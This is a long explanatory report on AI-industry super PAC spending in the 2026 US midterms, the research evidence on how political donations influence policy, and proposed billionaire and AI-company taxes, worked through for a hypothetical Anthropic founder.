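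The advocacy group Guardrails Action surveyed more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. Landymore reports that three-quarters said they would be less likely to vote for a candidate who had accepted a donation from an AI super PAC, and a quarter said they would switch parties to support a candidate who took a strong stand against AI companies and data centres. The survey is weak evidence of how people vote, because Guardrails Action campaigns against AI money and people often tell pollsters they'll punish something they barely think about when they vote. The donations in the question, as reported, would also be illegal, since super PACs may not donate to candidates.

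Another, simpler explanation for the losses is that it was a bad election for Republicans, and half of Leading the Future's money supported them. Republicans also lost the Senate races in Texas and North Carolina, where Citation Needed's *Elections* lists no AI super PAC spending. Graham might well have lost even if the industry had not supported him. The results alone cannot show whether candidates with AI money did worse than similar candidates without it.

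*Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an opinion article in In These Times, argues that the technology companies largely lost. That is a fair description of the competitive races if the companies' goal was to win seats, but a super PAC can also influence legislators it spends no money on.

### The threat to everyone else

The AI industry's election spending followed a model set by the crypto industry. In 2024 the crypto group Fairshake spent tens of millions of dollars against Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator and critic of the industry. After he lost, it said that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate". Brian Armstrong, the head of the crypto exchange Coinbase, said that being anti-crypto was "a good way to end your career". Congress passed its first major crypto law in July 2025. White argues that much of the crypto groups' leverage comes from lawmakers' fear of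 them. On this view, spending heavily to defeat a few politicians is enough to keep hundreds of others quiet.

Leading the Future appears to have tried the same thing with Bores. According to White's tracker, nearly all the money it spent attacking candidates went against him. A state legislator considering a similar AI bill might drop it for fear of attracting $8 million of hostile adverts, even if nobody ever spent the money. According to Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026), the AI companies and investors behind this spending wanted to punish lawmakers who push state rules.

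The threat works only if politicians believe it. Brown ran again in 2026 and won despite the $64 million that crypto groups spent to stop him, so White thinks lawmakers now have much less reason to be afraid. Public First, a rival network, also makes the AI industry's threat less frightening because it may spend $15 million defending anyone who writes an AI safety bill, though lawmakers can't count on that.

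But the threat remains. Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million in the bank, Stan reported, and its three largest funders could replace what it spent at any time. Deterrence is also hard to observe, because voting records don't show the bills that legislators were too frightened to write.

### Lobbying and gifts to party leaders

Companies can also influence legislation by lobbying, and federal law requires them to report each quarter how much they spend on it and on which subjects. The Reform Compass found that a group of large technology companies including OpenAI had 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. That figure probably overstates their effort on AI, because they also lobby on tax, competition and privacy.

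Direct gifts to candidates are much smaller than super PAC spending because the law limits how much each person can give to a campaign. These gifts often go to politicians in safe seats. According to White's tracker, donors linked to AI companies gave $108,887 to Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and $104,300 to Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats. Neither needed the money to win, so the gifts were more likely a way to stay on good terms with the people who decide which bills reach a vote.

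### The bills before Congress

As of early December 2026, the main federal proposals on advanced AI were these, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) and, for the last one, Reason magazine:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would create a federal AI regulator and let the government block dangerous models, but would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model.
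- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm other people.
- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would outlaw AI systems far more capable than people and pause advanced AI development.

None of the first three would override stronger state laws, which is what Leading the Future mainly wants from Congress. That is a poor return so far on $37.6 million of spending. But the network has a powerful ally in President Trump, who has asked Congress to override state AI laws.

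However, the bills are a limited test of the industry's influence, because a single member can introduce one and none has become law. Any that have not passed will expire when the new Congress meets in January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. If AI money frightens legislators, the effect is more likely to appear then, in how many co-sponsor the bills and whether party leaders allow a vote.

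## What studies find about donors' influence on policy

Billionaires and their families spent more than $2.6 billion on the 2024 federal elections, nearly a fifth of the total, according to the Roosevelt Institute report *Citizens United and the Decline of US Democracy* (Fordham 2025). The effect of this spending on policy is much harder to measure. Donors tend to back politicians who already agree with them, which makes money look more powerful than it is. Money can also look less powerful than it is if donors give mainly to wavering legislators and win some of them over, because the recipients will still side with donors less often than allies who needed no money.

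Money could also influence policy at several points. It might get a donor a meeting with a legislator or a senior aide, affect which proposals legislators draft, amend or bring to the floor, or change how they vote. A study that finds no effect on votes therefore provides little evidence about whether money affects meetings or proposals.

### Experiments on legislators and voters

*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes an experiment in which the liberal campaign group CREDO Action sought meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013, the group emailed the offices of 191 representatives from one party who had not yet co-sponsored the bill. The people due to attend were local members of the group who had given money to political campaigns, but the group told only 64 offices, chosen at random, that they were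 donors. The email to those offices described them as "local campaign donors", while the otherwise identical email to the other 127 described them as "local constituents".

| Most senior person the group met | Offices told "constituents" | Offices told "donors" |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior official | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

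The word "donors" made little difference to whether the group got a meeting, but a large difference to whom it met. Chance alone would produce gaps as large as those for senior officials less than 1% of the time. The result for members of Congress is less certain because so few of them met the group: five in the 64 offices where the word was used, and three in the 127 where it was not.

The email did not say that anyone had given to the legislator, or how much. Kalla and Broockman think large donors who know a legislator personally would get at least as much special treatment. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. They also couldn't tell whether the meetings achieved anything. Only nine legislators co-sponsored the bill during the study, and the proportion was the same in both groups.

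Donors do not seem to get better treatment everywhere. Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, tested how municipalities in five states handled requests for public records and found no evidence that donors had an advantage. But the result may not apply to meetings with a chief of staff, because officials have a legal duty to answer records requests but not to grant meetings.

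Money can also affect policy by deciding who gets elected, but experiments suggest this is hard to do. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 existing field experiments with nine of their own and found that, on average, campaign contact had no effect on which candidate people chose. Contact months before an election can change minds, but the effect wears off by election day, according to Mother Jones's account of the research. One exception is the labour organisation Working America, which ran early experiments to find out which voters it could persuade. In one state this brought it 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls and intuition would have done, according to the Scholars Strategy Network (2017).

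These results are weaker evidence about AI super PACs than they seem. Most of the experiments tested visits, phone calls and post, while super PACs mainly buy adverts. *Campaign Finance* (Weschle 2023), a review of the field, describes an experiment in which roughly $2 million of advertising in a race for governor had large but short-lived effects on voters' preferences. Other studies in the review find that television adverts matter most in races that get little attention. The zero average also applies only to general elections, in which most people stick with their party. Voters in a primary can't choose by party because all the candidates belong to the same one, and AI groups spent most of their 2026 money before the November general election.

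### State elections after Citizens United

In *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled that corporations and unions may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The ruling forced 23 states to drop bans on such spending and did not change the law in the other 27. Researchers can therefore compare the two groups before and after the ruling. Because the affected states did not choose the change, some other political shift is less likely to explain any difference.

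Independent spending grew by 127% in states where the *Citizens United* ruling struck down spending bans and by 48% in the rest, according to *Campaign Finance Regulations and Public Policy* (Gilens, Patterson and Haines, 2021). *How Citizens United gave Republicans a bonanza of seats* (Abdul-Razzak, Prato and Wolton, 2017) found that the ruling raised Republicans' share of state legislative seats by five percentage points. *Money Talks* (Klumpp, Mialon and Williams, 2012) estimated that it raised a Republican candidate's chance of winning by two to three percentage points.

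Small shifts like these can last if they come at the right moment. *Did Citizens United Cause Democratic Backsliding?* (2024) argues that the ruling made elections in the affected states less free and fair, largely because it tipped several close races just before legislators redrew the electoral districts.

The evidence on policy is more contested. Gilens and colleagues compared each affected state with a weighted mix of unaffected states whose policies had moved in the same way before 2010. They found that the ruling cut the top corporate tax rate by about 4%, or 8% in states that had banned corporate but not union spending. The affected states also made it harder to sue companies, but their laws on abortion, guns and the seizure of private property showed no clear change. If Republican victories alone had caused the tax cuts, abortion and gun laws would probably have changed too, so this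 suggests that business money had an effect of its own.

Slattery, Tazhitdinova and Robinson (2022), in *Corporate Political Spending and State Tax Policy*, studied the same ruling but found no detectable effect on tax rates, tax revenue or special deals for individual companies. They compared average changes in 21 affected and 27 unaffected states over ten years. They argue that the weighted comparisons leave too much to the researcher's judgement. They also point out that a 4% cut takes only about 0.28 percentage points off the average rate.

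But the two studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions do. For most tax rates, Slattery and colleagues could rule out only changes larger than 10% to 20%, so their method could easily miss a cut of 4%. There may still be a small effect on state taxes, though a large one looks unlikely. Slattery and colleagues also offer the explanation that the old bans may never have limited corporate influence. If so, lifting them was a poor test of how much money influences policy, which would weaken every study of this kind.

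In elections to Congress, each side's spending seems to cancel out much of the effect of the other's. *The Equilibrium Effects of Campaign Finance Deregulation on US Elections* (Cox, 2026) used data from 2010 to 2020 to estimate a model in which candidates, political committees and voters all respond to one another. When super PACs on one side spent more, the other side's response limited the net effect. This balance depends on both sides having money. In an earlier version, Cox (2024) simulated a ban on one party's super PACs and got lopsided results. That version also found that super PACs pressured incumbents they opposed to take more moderate positions, so spending can influence what politicians stand for even when it doesn't change who wins.

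### Companies whose candidates barely won

When a company has funded one candidate in a very close race, luck largely decides whether that candidate wins. If donations buy favours, the company's shares should do better after a narrow win than after a narrow loss.

Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch tested this with data on nearly 19,000 elections and nearly 3,000 companies over more than three decades. In their summary for the Cato Institute, they report that share prices moved almost identically after narrow wins and narrow losses. The same was true when they looked only at Senate races, larger companies, or elections after *Citizens United*.

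The study could rule out an average gain of more than 0.3% of a company's value for each extra supporter elected. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, such as Anthropic at its offer price on the wider share count, 0.3% is $4.5 billion, or 225 times what it gave Public First Action. The study therefore doesn't rule out returns that would make political giving an excellent investment for a giant company. It also wouldn't detect influence that a company has over both candidates. If both are equally afraid of the company's money, its share price wouldn't depend on which of them wins.

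*Valuing Changes in Political Networks* (Akey 2013) found much larger effects. After close special elections, which fill vacant seats between regular ones, companies that had backed the winner gained 1.7% to 6.8% of their value relative to those that had backed the loser. Little else is happening at these times to move share prices, but special elections are few, so a handful of unusual cases could drive the result. *Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Contributions* supports Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch. It examined decisions on campaign finance rules that affected hundreds of millions of dollars of corporate giving and found no apparent reaction in the share prices of heavy donors, so investors evidently did not think the donations were worth much.

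### Whose preferences predict policy

The best-known evidence that the rich get the policies they want is a correlation. Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, took 1,779 policy questions from opinion surveys and checked whether the government later adopted each policy. The preferences of affluent people and the positions of business groups helped predict the outcome. Once Gilens and Page took those into account, the preferences of average citizens made almost no difference.

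Average citizens may still often get what they want. Winship points out in *There Are Really Few Disagreements Between Classes* that the correlation between middle-class and upper-income preferences across these questions is 0.78, where 1 would mean that they always moved together. This similarity makes it hard to tell which group the government is following.

The informative cases are the few in which the two groups disagree. In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien looked at how often each group won them. They found that the groups agree more than 90% of the time and that the rich win only slightly more often when the groups disagree, as quoted in Washington Monthly's *To Influence Policy, You Have to Be More Than Rich* (2016). But counting majorities treats 51% support the same as 80%, and a bare majority is often not enough in a system that favours the status quo.

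A bigger problem for applying this research to the November warning is that its affluent people are at the 90th percentile of income, which meant about $135,000 a year in 2010. Gilens explains in *Affluence & Influence* that surveys include too few truly rich people to measure their views. In an exchange with the statistician Andrew Gelman, published as *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires of the low- and middle-income citizens”?* (2026), the political scientist Peter Enns says that researchers should stop drawing conclusions about the super-rich from this group. Gelman agrees that the surveys don't cover the super-rich, but he finds it hard to imagine that influence doesn't rise a lot between the 90th percentile and the top, which is a reasonable guess.

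The correlation also doesn't show that donations are the cause, since affluent people vote more often and have more in common with politicians. Researchers have found a similar tilt towards the affluent in Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden, where private money plays a much smaller part in campaigns.

### Why companies give so little

In 2003 the political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder argued that if donations reliably bought government decisions, which can be worth billions to a company, companies should give as much as the law allows. But almost all corporate political action committees, which collect donations from employees, gave far less than the legal limit. The three concluded that even business donors give mostly to express support, not as an investment.

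They also surveyed 36 earlier studies of donations and votes in Congress. Weschle reports that only about a quarter of the statistical tests in these studies linked corporate money to votes in the donors' favour. But small studies can each miss an effect that pooling them would reveal. Thomas Stratmann pooled studies of this kind in 2005 and rejected the conclusion that donations had no effect on votes.

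Some donors clearly want influence. *Influence-Seeking in U.S. Corporate Elites' Campaign Contribution Behavior* followed 401,557 corporate leaders from 1999 to 2018 and found that their donations to a politician rose by 11% when the politician joined a committee relevant to their company. But without that motive, they would have given only $20 million less over the period, or about $1 million a year.

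These sums may be small because money buys little influence. Gilens and colleagues suggest that companies don't need to spend much as long as politicians know they could. Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch mention a third possible explanation, which is that the benefits go to the company, so even a chief executive gains too little personally to justify a donation.

That last explanation may not apply to people with very large stakes. A rule that raised a company's value by 0.1% would be worth about $20 million to a founder who owned $20 billion of its stock, more than enough to pay for a serious campaign in a congressional primary. None of these studies tests this reasoning, but if it is right, concentrated ownership removes one reason there has been so little money in politics.

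### Influence before the vote

The conflicting results make more sense if donors' money influences bills mostly before legislators vote on them. Votes are public, and both donors and politicians have reasons to hide favours. Changing one sentence of a bill in committee can be worth a great deal to one company, and few outsiders will notice.

According to Weschle's review, politicians who received a company's donations were 8 to 11 percentage points more likely to work on bills the company had lobbied on. Senators were also more likely to propose amendments that closely resembled a lobbying group's wording if the group had hosted a fundraiser for them. In normal times donations were unrelated to votes, but after natural disasters, when the press and public were distracted, legislators voted with their donors more often.

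Weschle concludes that the old view that money has almost no power in politics no longer holds, but the evidence is uneven. Experiments that used random assignment show that donors get better access. Much of the evidence on amendments is correlational, and a senator may give a group time and offer amendments for it because they were already allies. Access also doesn't guarantee persuasion, since a legislator can listen to a donor and then vote the other way.

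### What this implies for AI rules

If money works best on details that few people follow, donors have plenty of opportunities to influence AI regulation. A bill's effect can depend on how it defines an advanced model or who may carry out safety tests. Governments also lack people who can judge such details for themselves. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites a severe shortage of federal staff with AI expertise, and argues that large technology companies are ideally placed to win favourable laws because they have so much at stake while each voter has little. Access should therefore be more valuable in AI policy than in most fields, but this is an inference from research on other industries.

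*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested for "information capture", in which companies gain control over regulators by supplying most of the technical material. The study collected 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and found less corporate dominance than critics might expect. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law.

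This is good evidence against capture through public comments alone. It does not cover private meetings or donations, and Tran and colleagues did not measure whose advice the agencies followed. Earlier research they review found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules, so a company might cite less and still get more of what it wants.

Public attention works against the donors. Most of the Republicans AI groups supported in close races in November 2026 lost, and data centres became a local issue in many places. Politicians may be reluctant to do the industry a favour if they expect voters to notice. If the pattern Weschle describes holds, money would have less effect on a well-publicised vote to override state AI laws than on the definitions in the bill.

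A company that wants no new rules can succeed just by keeping a bill off the agenda. Because AI models improve within months, delaying a bill by two years may help the company as much as defeating it.

The balance may also change as the companies grow. *The Closing Window* (2026) predicts that AI companies will gain political and economic power, lobby against restraints on their technology, and perhaps use their own AI systems to sway public opinion. None of the older experiments tested this use of AI.

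## The taxes proposed and what they would take from a founder

Members of Congress have proposed taxes on billionaires' wealth, their unrealised gains and loans against their shares, and on the stock of AI companies. None has become law. After the Democrats' gains in November, campaigners called for a federal wealth tax within the new Congress's first 100 days, according to Common Dreams' *After Failed Effort by Billionaires Like Elon Musk to Buy 2026 Midterms* (2026). Congress is very unlikely to pass one by then. President Trump can veto a tax bill, Democrats lack the votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and some moderate Democrats are wary of higher taxes, as Rainey (2026) explains in *Democrats Eye New Wealth Taxes, Even as California Ballot Initiative Falters*.

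The table applies each proposal to a founder like one of Anthropic's seven, with 240 million shares worth about $20 billion that cost almost nothing, and no other property or debts. It assumes that the share price rises 6.5% a year after inflation. The 400 largest American fortunes grew at that average rate from 1982 to 2025, according to Saez and Zucman (2026) in a letter supporting one of the wealth taxes. The stock pays no dividends, so the founder sells shares to pay each bill. Those sales bring their own capital gains tax of 23.8%, which means that raising $1 billion takes about $1.31 billion of stock. (With California's tax it would take $1.59 billion, but the table leaves out state taxes.)

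| Proposal | First payment | Shares sold to make it | Wealth after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new tax | none | none | $37.5 billion |
| Warren's wealth tax, 2% to 3% a year | $589 million | 9.3 million | $25.3 billion |
| Sanders and Khanna's wealth tax, 5% a year | $1 billion | 15.7 million | $19.0 billion |
| One-time IPO tax, at an illustrative 5% | $1 billion | 15.7 million | $35.1 billion |
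| Yearly tax on unrealised gains | $904 million | 10.9 million | $26.0 billion |
| Tax on loans against shares | none without a loan | none | $37.5 billion |
| Tax on gains at death | none during life | none | $37.5 billion |
| Sanders's 50% tax on AI companies' stock | no cash | none, but the stake loses half its value | $18.8 billion |

### Yearly wealth taxes

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Ro Khanna propose the highest yearly rate. Their bill, *The Make Billionaires Pay Their Fair Share Act* (Sanders and Khanna, 2026), would charge 5% a year on the net worth of 938 billionaires, who together own $8.2 trillion. Khanna introduced it in the House in March, and it went to committee.

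The tax would apply to a billionaire's whole fortune, including the first billion, so someone just above $1 billion would owe $50 million a year and someone just below it would owe nothing. In *How Much Revenue Would Senator Sanders' Wealth Tax Proposal Really Raise?*, a Tax Foundation analysis, Watson and Durante warn that people near the threshold would have a strong reason to report slightly less wealth.

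Saez and Zucman estimate that the tax would raise $4.4 trillion over ten years, assuming that billionaires avoid only 10% of it. Watson and Durante assume billionaires would avoid about a third, which lowers the total to $3.3 trillion, and cite another estimate of $2.3 trillion. The 10% figure is more believable for AI founders than for most billionaires, because listed shares are hard to hide or undervalue and US citizens owe federal tax wherever they live.

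Senator Elizabeth Warren's tax has lower rates but would reach far more people. The *Ultra-Millionaire Tax Act of 2026* (Warren, Jayapal and Boyle, 2026) would tax household wealth above $50 million at 2% a year, with a further 1% on wealth above $1 billion. About 260,000 households would pay. Ten other senators sponsored the Senate bill, which went to the Finance Committee in March.

In a letter to Warren, Saez and Zucman (2026) estimate that this tax would raise $6.17 trillion over ten years, more than the Sanders tax, because around two-thirds of the wealth it covers belongs to non-billionaires. They also note that the extra rate on billionaires would rise from 1% to 4% if Congress created universal public health insurance. At the higher rate, the founder's first bill would be about $1.16 billion.

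Some technology billionaires object that they could pay a wealth tax only by selling off their companies and cutting jobs. Brian Galle, a law professor who helped design California's billionaire tax, told Fortune (2026) it was "just nonsense" that a 1% yearly tax would force them to sell a meaningful part of their assets.

He is right about a 1% tax, but under a 5% tax the founder in the example would sell 6.6% of their remaining shares every year and have only about half of them left after ten years. The company still wouldn't have to fire anyone, because the money would come from whoever buys the shares. The sales wouldn't overwhelm the market either. Anthropic's seven founders would together sell about 110 million shares in the first year, while the lock-up agreements free 303 million for sale on 5 January alone. The cash objection is much stronger for the owner of a private company whose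 shares have no ready buyers.

Another objection is that a wealth tax discourages investment. Watson and Durante point out that a 5% wealth tax on an asset that earns 5% a year takes the entire return. They expect some billionaires to spend their money instead of investing it. In the table's example, the wealth tax and the capital gains tax on the sales together take slightly more than the yearly growth, so the fortune shrinks.

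This would probably not stop many people from founding AI companies, since a founder who started with nothing would still have $19 billion. The result also depends heavily on the growth rate. According to Saez and Zucman, American billionaires' wealth grew 20% to 28% in each of the three years to 2025. If the founder's shares rose 20% a year, the fortune would reach about $63 billion after ten years of the 5% tax, compared with $124 billion without it.

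### A one-time tax on IPO windfalls

Action Collective wants a tax on IPO windfalls but does not define a windfall, and no member of Congress appears to have introduced the tax. It could apply to the whole value of an insider's stake on the listing date or only to the rise in value since the last private funding round. The table applies the 5% rate from California's proposal to the whole stake.

A listing is a natural time to tax a founder because the shares then have a market price, but it is a bad time to collect cash. Anthropic's founders could not sell on the first day, and the price was so unstable over the first two and a half weeks that a 5% tax on one founder's stake would have ranged from about $905 million to $1.38 billion.

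Congress could reduce the second problem by using an average price over several months, or avoid both problems by collecting the tax in shares. Five per cent of 240 million shares is 12 million shares at any price, and the founder wouldn't need a buyer. If Congress did not treat the transfer as a sale, the founder would also give up fewer shares than the 15.7 million they would have to sell to pay in cash.

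A tax triggered by an IPO would give founders a reason to keep their companies private for longer. Some probably would, because they can already raise billions from private investors.

### Taxes on unrealised gains

Senator Ron Wyden promotes the Billionaires Income Tax, which would tax the yearly rise in the value of listed stock whether or not the owner sells. According to *The Billionaires Income Tax* (2025), from Senator Fetterman's office, it would cover fewer than 1,000 people, those with more than $100 million of income or $1 billion of assets for three years in a row. Wyden says it would raise more than $500 billion over ten years, Thomson Reuters reports.

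The first bill would be the largest because it would cover all the gains an owner had built up so far. Owners could pay it over five years and leave out up to $1 billion of stock in one company, an exception meant to help founders keep control. For the founder in the example, the exception protects only a twentieth of the stake. At the current 23.8% rate, the tax on the other $19 billion would be about $4.5 billion, or $904 million a year for five years, plus tax on each year's new gains.

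The founder has already paid income tax on most of the $26.0 billion in the table. Under current law the founder would have $37.5 billion, but would owe up to $8.9 billion in federal tax if they sold it all.

Volatile prices are a bigger problem for this tax than for a wealth tax. If the stock halved the year after the first bill, the founder would owe about $2.3 billion of tax on gains that had vanished. The proposal partly deals with this by letting owners deduct losses. In some cases, they could also set losses against gains from up to three years earlier and recover the tax. But a founder whose shares collapsed after four years might have to wait for new gains to use the deduction.

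By contrast, the owner of private shares would pay nothing until selling them, but would then owe the usual tax plus a charge similar to interest for the years of delay. Going public would therefore make a founder's tax due sooner, though the charge would make it less profitable to put off a listing.

The economist Danny Yagan, who worked on the estimates of billionaires' tax rates, described a related idea, a minimum tax, to the Senate Budget Committee. Covered households that paid less than 25% of their income in tax, counting unrealised gains as income, would owe the difference. Yagan said they could spread the payments over five to nine years and later subtract them from the tax due when they sold, gave away or bequeathed the asset. On $20 billion of gains, the minimum tax would be $5 billion, or about $556 million a year over nine years.

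A bill for such a tax would let people defer payment, at an extra cost, if easily traded assets made up no more than 20% of their wealth, according to a summary from Representative Cohen's office. A founder of a private company would usually qualify, but would lose that option when the company listed.

### Taxes on loans and at death

Senator Ruben Gallego's ROBINHOOD Act would treat a loan as if the borrower had sold shares worth the same amount. It would apply to people with income above $100 million or assets above $1 billion, according to Gallego's office. The founder would owe $47.6 million on a $200 million loan, and nothing if they didn't borrow.

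The U.S. Congress record of the *ROBINHOOD Act of 2026* shows that Gallego introduced the bill in June without co-sponsors. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic organisation that supports taxing such loans, cites estimates that similar taxes would raise $100 billion to $147 billion. That is about 3% of what Saez and Zucman expect the Sanders wealth tax to raise, which fits the finding that most of the rich borrow little.

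The Tax Policy Center's *The Rich's Real Tax Trick Isn't 'Buy, Borrow, Die'* argues that higher rates on top earners' income and capital gains would raise more money, with fewer legal and practical difficulties. Senator Chris Van Hollen has proposed raising the top capital gains rate from 23.8% to 35.8%, Rainey reports. The higher rate would work well against investors who regularly sell assets or collect dividends, but it would take nothing from a founder who keeps a single stock that pays no dividend.

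If Congress taxed gains at death as if the assets had been sold, and that founder died after ten years, the income tax would be $8.9 billion at the current rate, before any estate tax. *Taxing Capital Gains at Death at a Rate Higher Than During Life* (Rosenthal and McClelland, 2025) estimates that Americans worth more than $100 million held $13.4 trillion of unrealised gains in 2025. A higher rate at death, as in the article's title, would give owners a reason to sell earlier.

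Under a milder reform, heirs would take on the owner's original basis and owe tax on the whole gain when they sold. Congress enacted such a rule in 1976 but repealed it in 1980 before it took effect. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the reform would raise almost $200 billion over ten years, according to Brookings. The Tax Foundation estimates that taxing gains at death and abolishing the estate tax would raise $231 billion.

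These taxes do little to prevent entrenchment during a founder's lifetime. A 45-year-old founder could keep the entire fortune, and use it politically, for another 40 years.

### Half of the company's stock

Sanders's other bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would tax the companies. He introduced it on 18 June, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Introduces Bill to 'Thwart Big Tech Oligarchs' Via 50% Public Stake*. Any company with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue would have to hand half of its equity to a public fund. Companies already at that threshold would have 90 days after the bill became law, and others would have 90 days after reaching it. Large companies with other businesses, such as Google, would have to separate those businesses from their AI operations.

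The companies would pay in newly issued shares. For the public to own half of Anthropic, the company would issue one new share for every existing one. The founder would keep all 240 million shares, but each would represent half as much of the company, so the value of the stake would fall from $20 billion to about $10 billion. The founder would need no cash and realise no gain. If the shares' value then grew 6.5% a year, the founder would have $18.8 billion after ten years, almost the same as under the 5% yearly wealth tax.

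Every shareholder would bear the loss. Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price, so the fund would receive roughly $556 billion. About $70 billion of that would come from the seven founders, and the rest from Amazon, Google, employees, other investors and people who bought in the IPO, including savers with index funds. The proposal is therefore poorly targeted as a tax on billionaires, though Sanders's purpose is to give the public a stake in the industry.

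Sanders estimates that the fund would receive stock worth $7 trillion. It would pay out only 5% of its value each year, about $350 billion, partly as direct payments of more than $1,000 a person.

The law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz developed the idea behind the bill. In *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, they argue that lawmakers wrongly assume people must pay taxes in cash. They cite a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore its oyster beds. They say a tax paid in shares can raise money and redistribute wealth while giving the public a vote in how the companies behave.

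They also argue that the fund could regularly sell shares without losing influence. That seems optimistic. If the companies paid no dividends, the fund would have to sell 5% of its stock each year to make its payments. Its 50% stake in an AI company would shrink to about 30% in ten years.

The Cato Institute objects that a government with a financial stake in AI companies cannot regulate them neutrally, as Gioino (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI*. This is a serious problem for a tax meant to protect AI rules, because a strict safety law that lowered share prices would also lower the yearly payment to every American. Sanders's answer is a bipartisan seven-member commission with a duty to promote public safety and workers' welfare as well as the fund's finances. But the president would nominate its members, so their independence would depend partly on who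 held office.

President Trump and OpenAI's Sam Altman have both said they like the idea of public ownership, though Altman rejects a 50% stake. Bearer-Friend and Polcz report that the two then began to discuss a voluntary arrangement, and call it a form of corruption in which companies would offer shares in return for light regulation. They predict that the public would get shares without votes. The deal's terms were not known, but a voluntary gift would certainly give the companies more control over the conditions than a tax would.

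### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

Besides the public wealth fund and the taxes on AI-driven returns, OpenAI's April proposals included a tax on automated labour, Axios reported. Anthropic published its own proposals in June. According to *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026), the company made separate recommendations for unemployment of 5%, 10% and an unprecedented level. It suggested a basic income, public wealth funds and other ways to share company equity only for the third case.

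Dario Amodei wrote that the government could pay for a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or by raising the capital gains tax. A tax on companies would lower the value of founders' shares, while a higher capital gains tax would cost founders nothing unless they sold.

In a January essay, Amodei warned the rich that if they did not support a good version of higher taxes on AI wealth, they would get a bad one "designed by a mob". The argument appeals to billionaires' self-interest rather than their generosity. It also makes some sense, because badly designed taxes, such as one with a sudden jump at $1 billion, can harm people without raising much money.

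But the threat has to be credible, and California's voters had rejected even a one-time 5% tax by the time Anthropic listed. A billionaire might reasonably conclude that fighting each proposal is cheaper than supporting a moderate one. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, took a middle position in June, opposing the state's tax while calling for a national billionaire tax and a federal stake in AI companies, Fortune (2026) reported.

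### Constitutional limits

The Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population. Suppose two states have the same number of people, but billionaires in one own 100 times as much as those in the other. Each state would have to pay the same total, so the tax rate in the poorer state would be 100 times as high. No workable wealth tax could meet this requirement. The Sixteenth Amendment, adopted in 1913, exempts income taxes from it.

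Supporters of a wealth tax argue that the term "direct taxes" originally covered only land taxes and fixed per-person taxes. Opponents reply that a tax on owning property is the clearest example of a direct tax. The Supreme Court has never ruled on a modern federal wealth tax.

*Moore v. United States* (2024) came close to the issue. Charles and Kathleen Moore owned about 13% of an Indian company that had made profits but not paid them out. A 2017 law imposed a one-time tax on American shareholders for such profits, and the couple challenged their bill of almost $15,000, arguing that they had received no income. The Court upheld the tax by seven votes to two, holding that Congress may tax shareholders on income their company has realised.

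The majority expressly declined to decide whether Congress may tax wealth or a rise in the value of property. Four of the nine justices, in separate opinions, indicated that income must be realised before Congress can tax it without dividing the tax among the states. Opponents of a tax on unrealised gains would therefore need only one more vote. The ruling gives that tax little support, because a founder's paper gain comes from the share price and may not reflect any company profit.

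The other proposals vary in how open they are to legal challenge. Congress can raise capital gains rates without constitutional difficulty. A tax at death is fairly safe, because the Supreme Court has long accepted the estate tax as a tax on transferring property. A tax on loans is less certain to survive, though the borrower at least receives cash.

Sanders calls his stock tax an excise, a type of tax that Congress need not divide among the states by population. The oyster-shell case supports his plan to collect the tax in something other than money. But half of a company's equity is a far larger demand than oyster shells, and the stock carries votes. Companies would surely argue that the government was taking their property without compensation.

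### Would a tax limit political spending?

Gordon and Patel complain in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that lawmakers are arguing over which AI tax to adopt before deciding what it should achieve. Their complaint applies to the November warning that Common Dreams reported, because a tax that addressed the warning would have to reduce insiders' power over AI rules.

A one-time 5% tax would still leave a founder who has $20 billion with $19 billion, more than 100 times the AI industry's $180 million in political giving. At 6.5% annual growth, the remaining shares would gain $180 million in about two months. The tax would have to take more than 99% to bring the founder down to $180 million.

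Supporters of wealth taxes reply that yearly taxes compound. Saez and Zucman calculate that after 15 years, a 5% yearly tax would leave a typical billionaire with about half the wealth they would have had without it. They estimate that if the tax had existed since 1980, the ten richest Americans would have been worth a combined $888 billion at the end of 2025 instead of $2.6 trillion.

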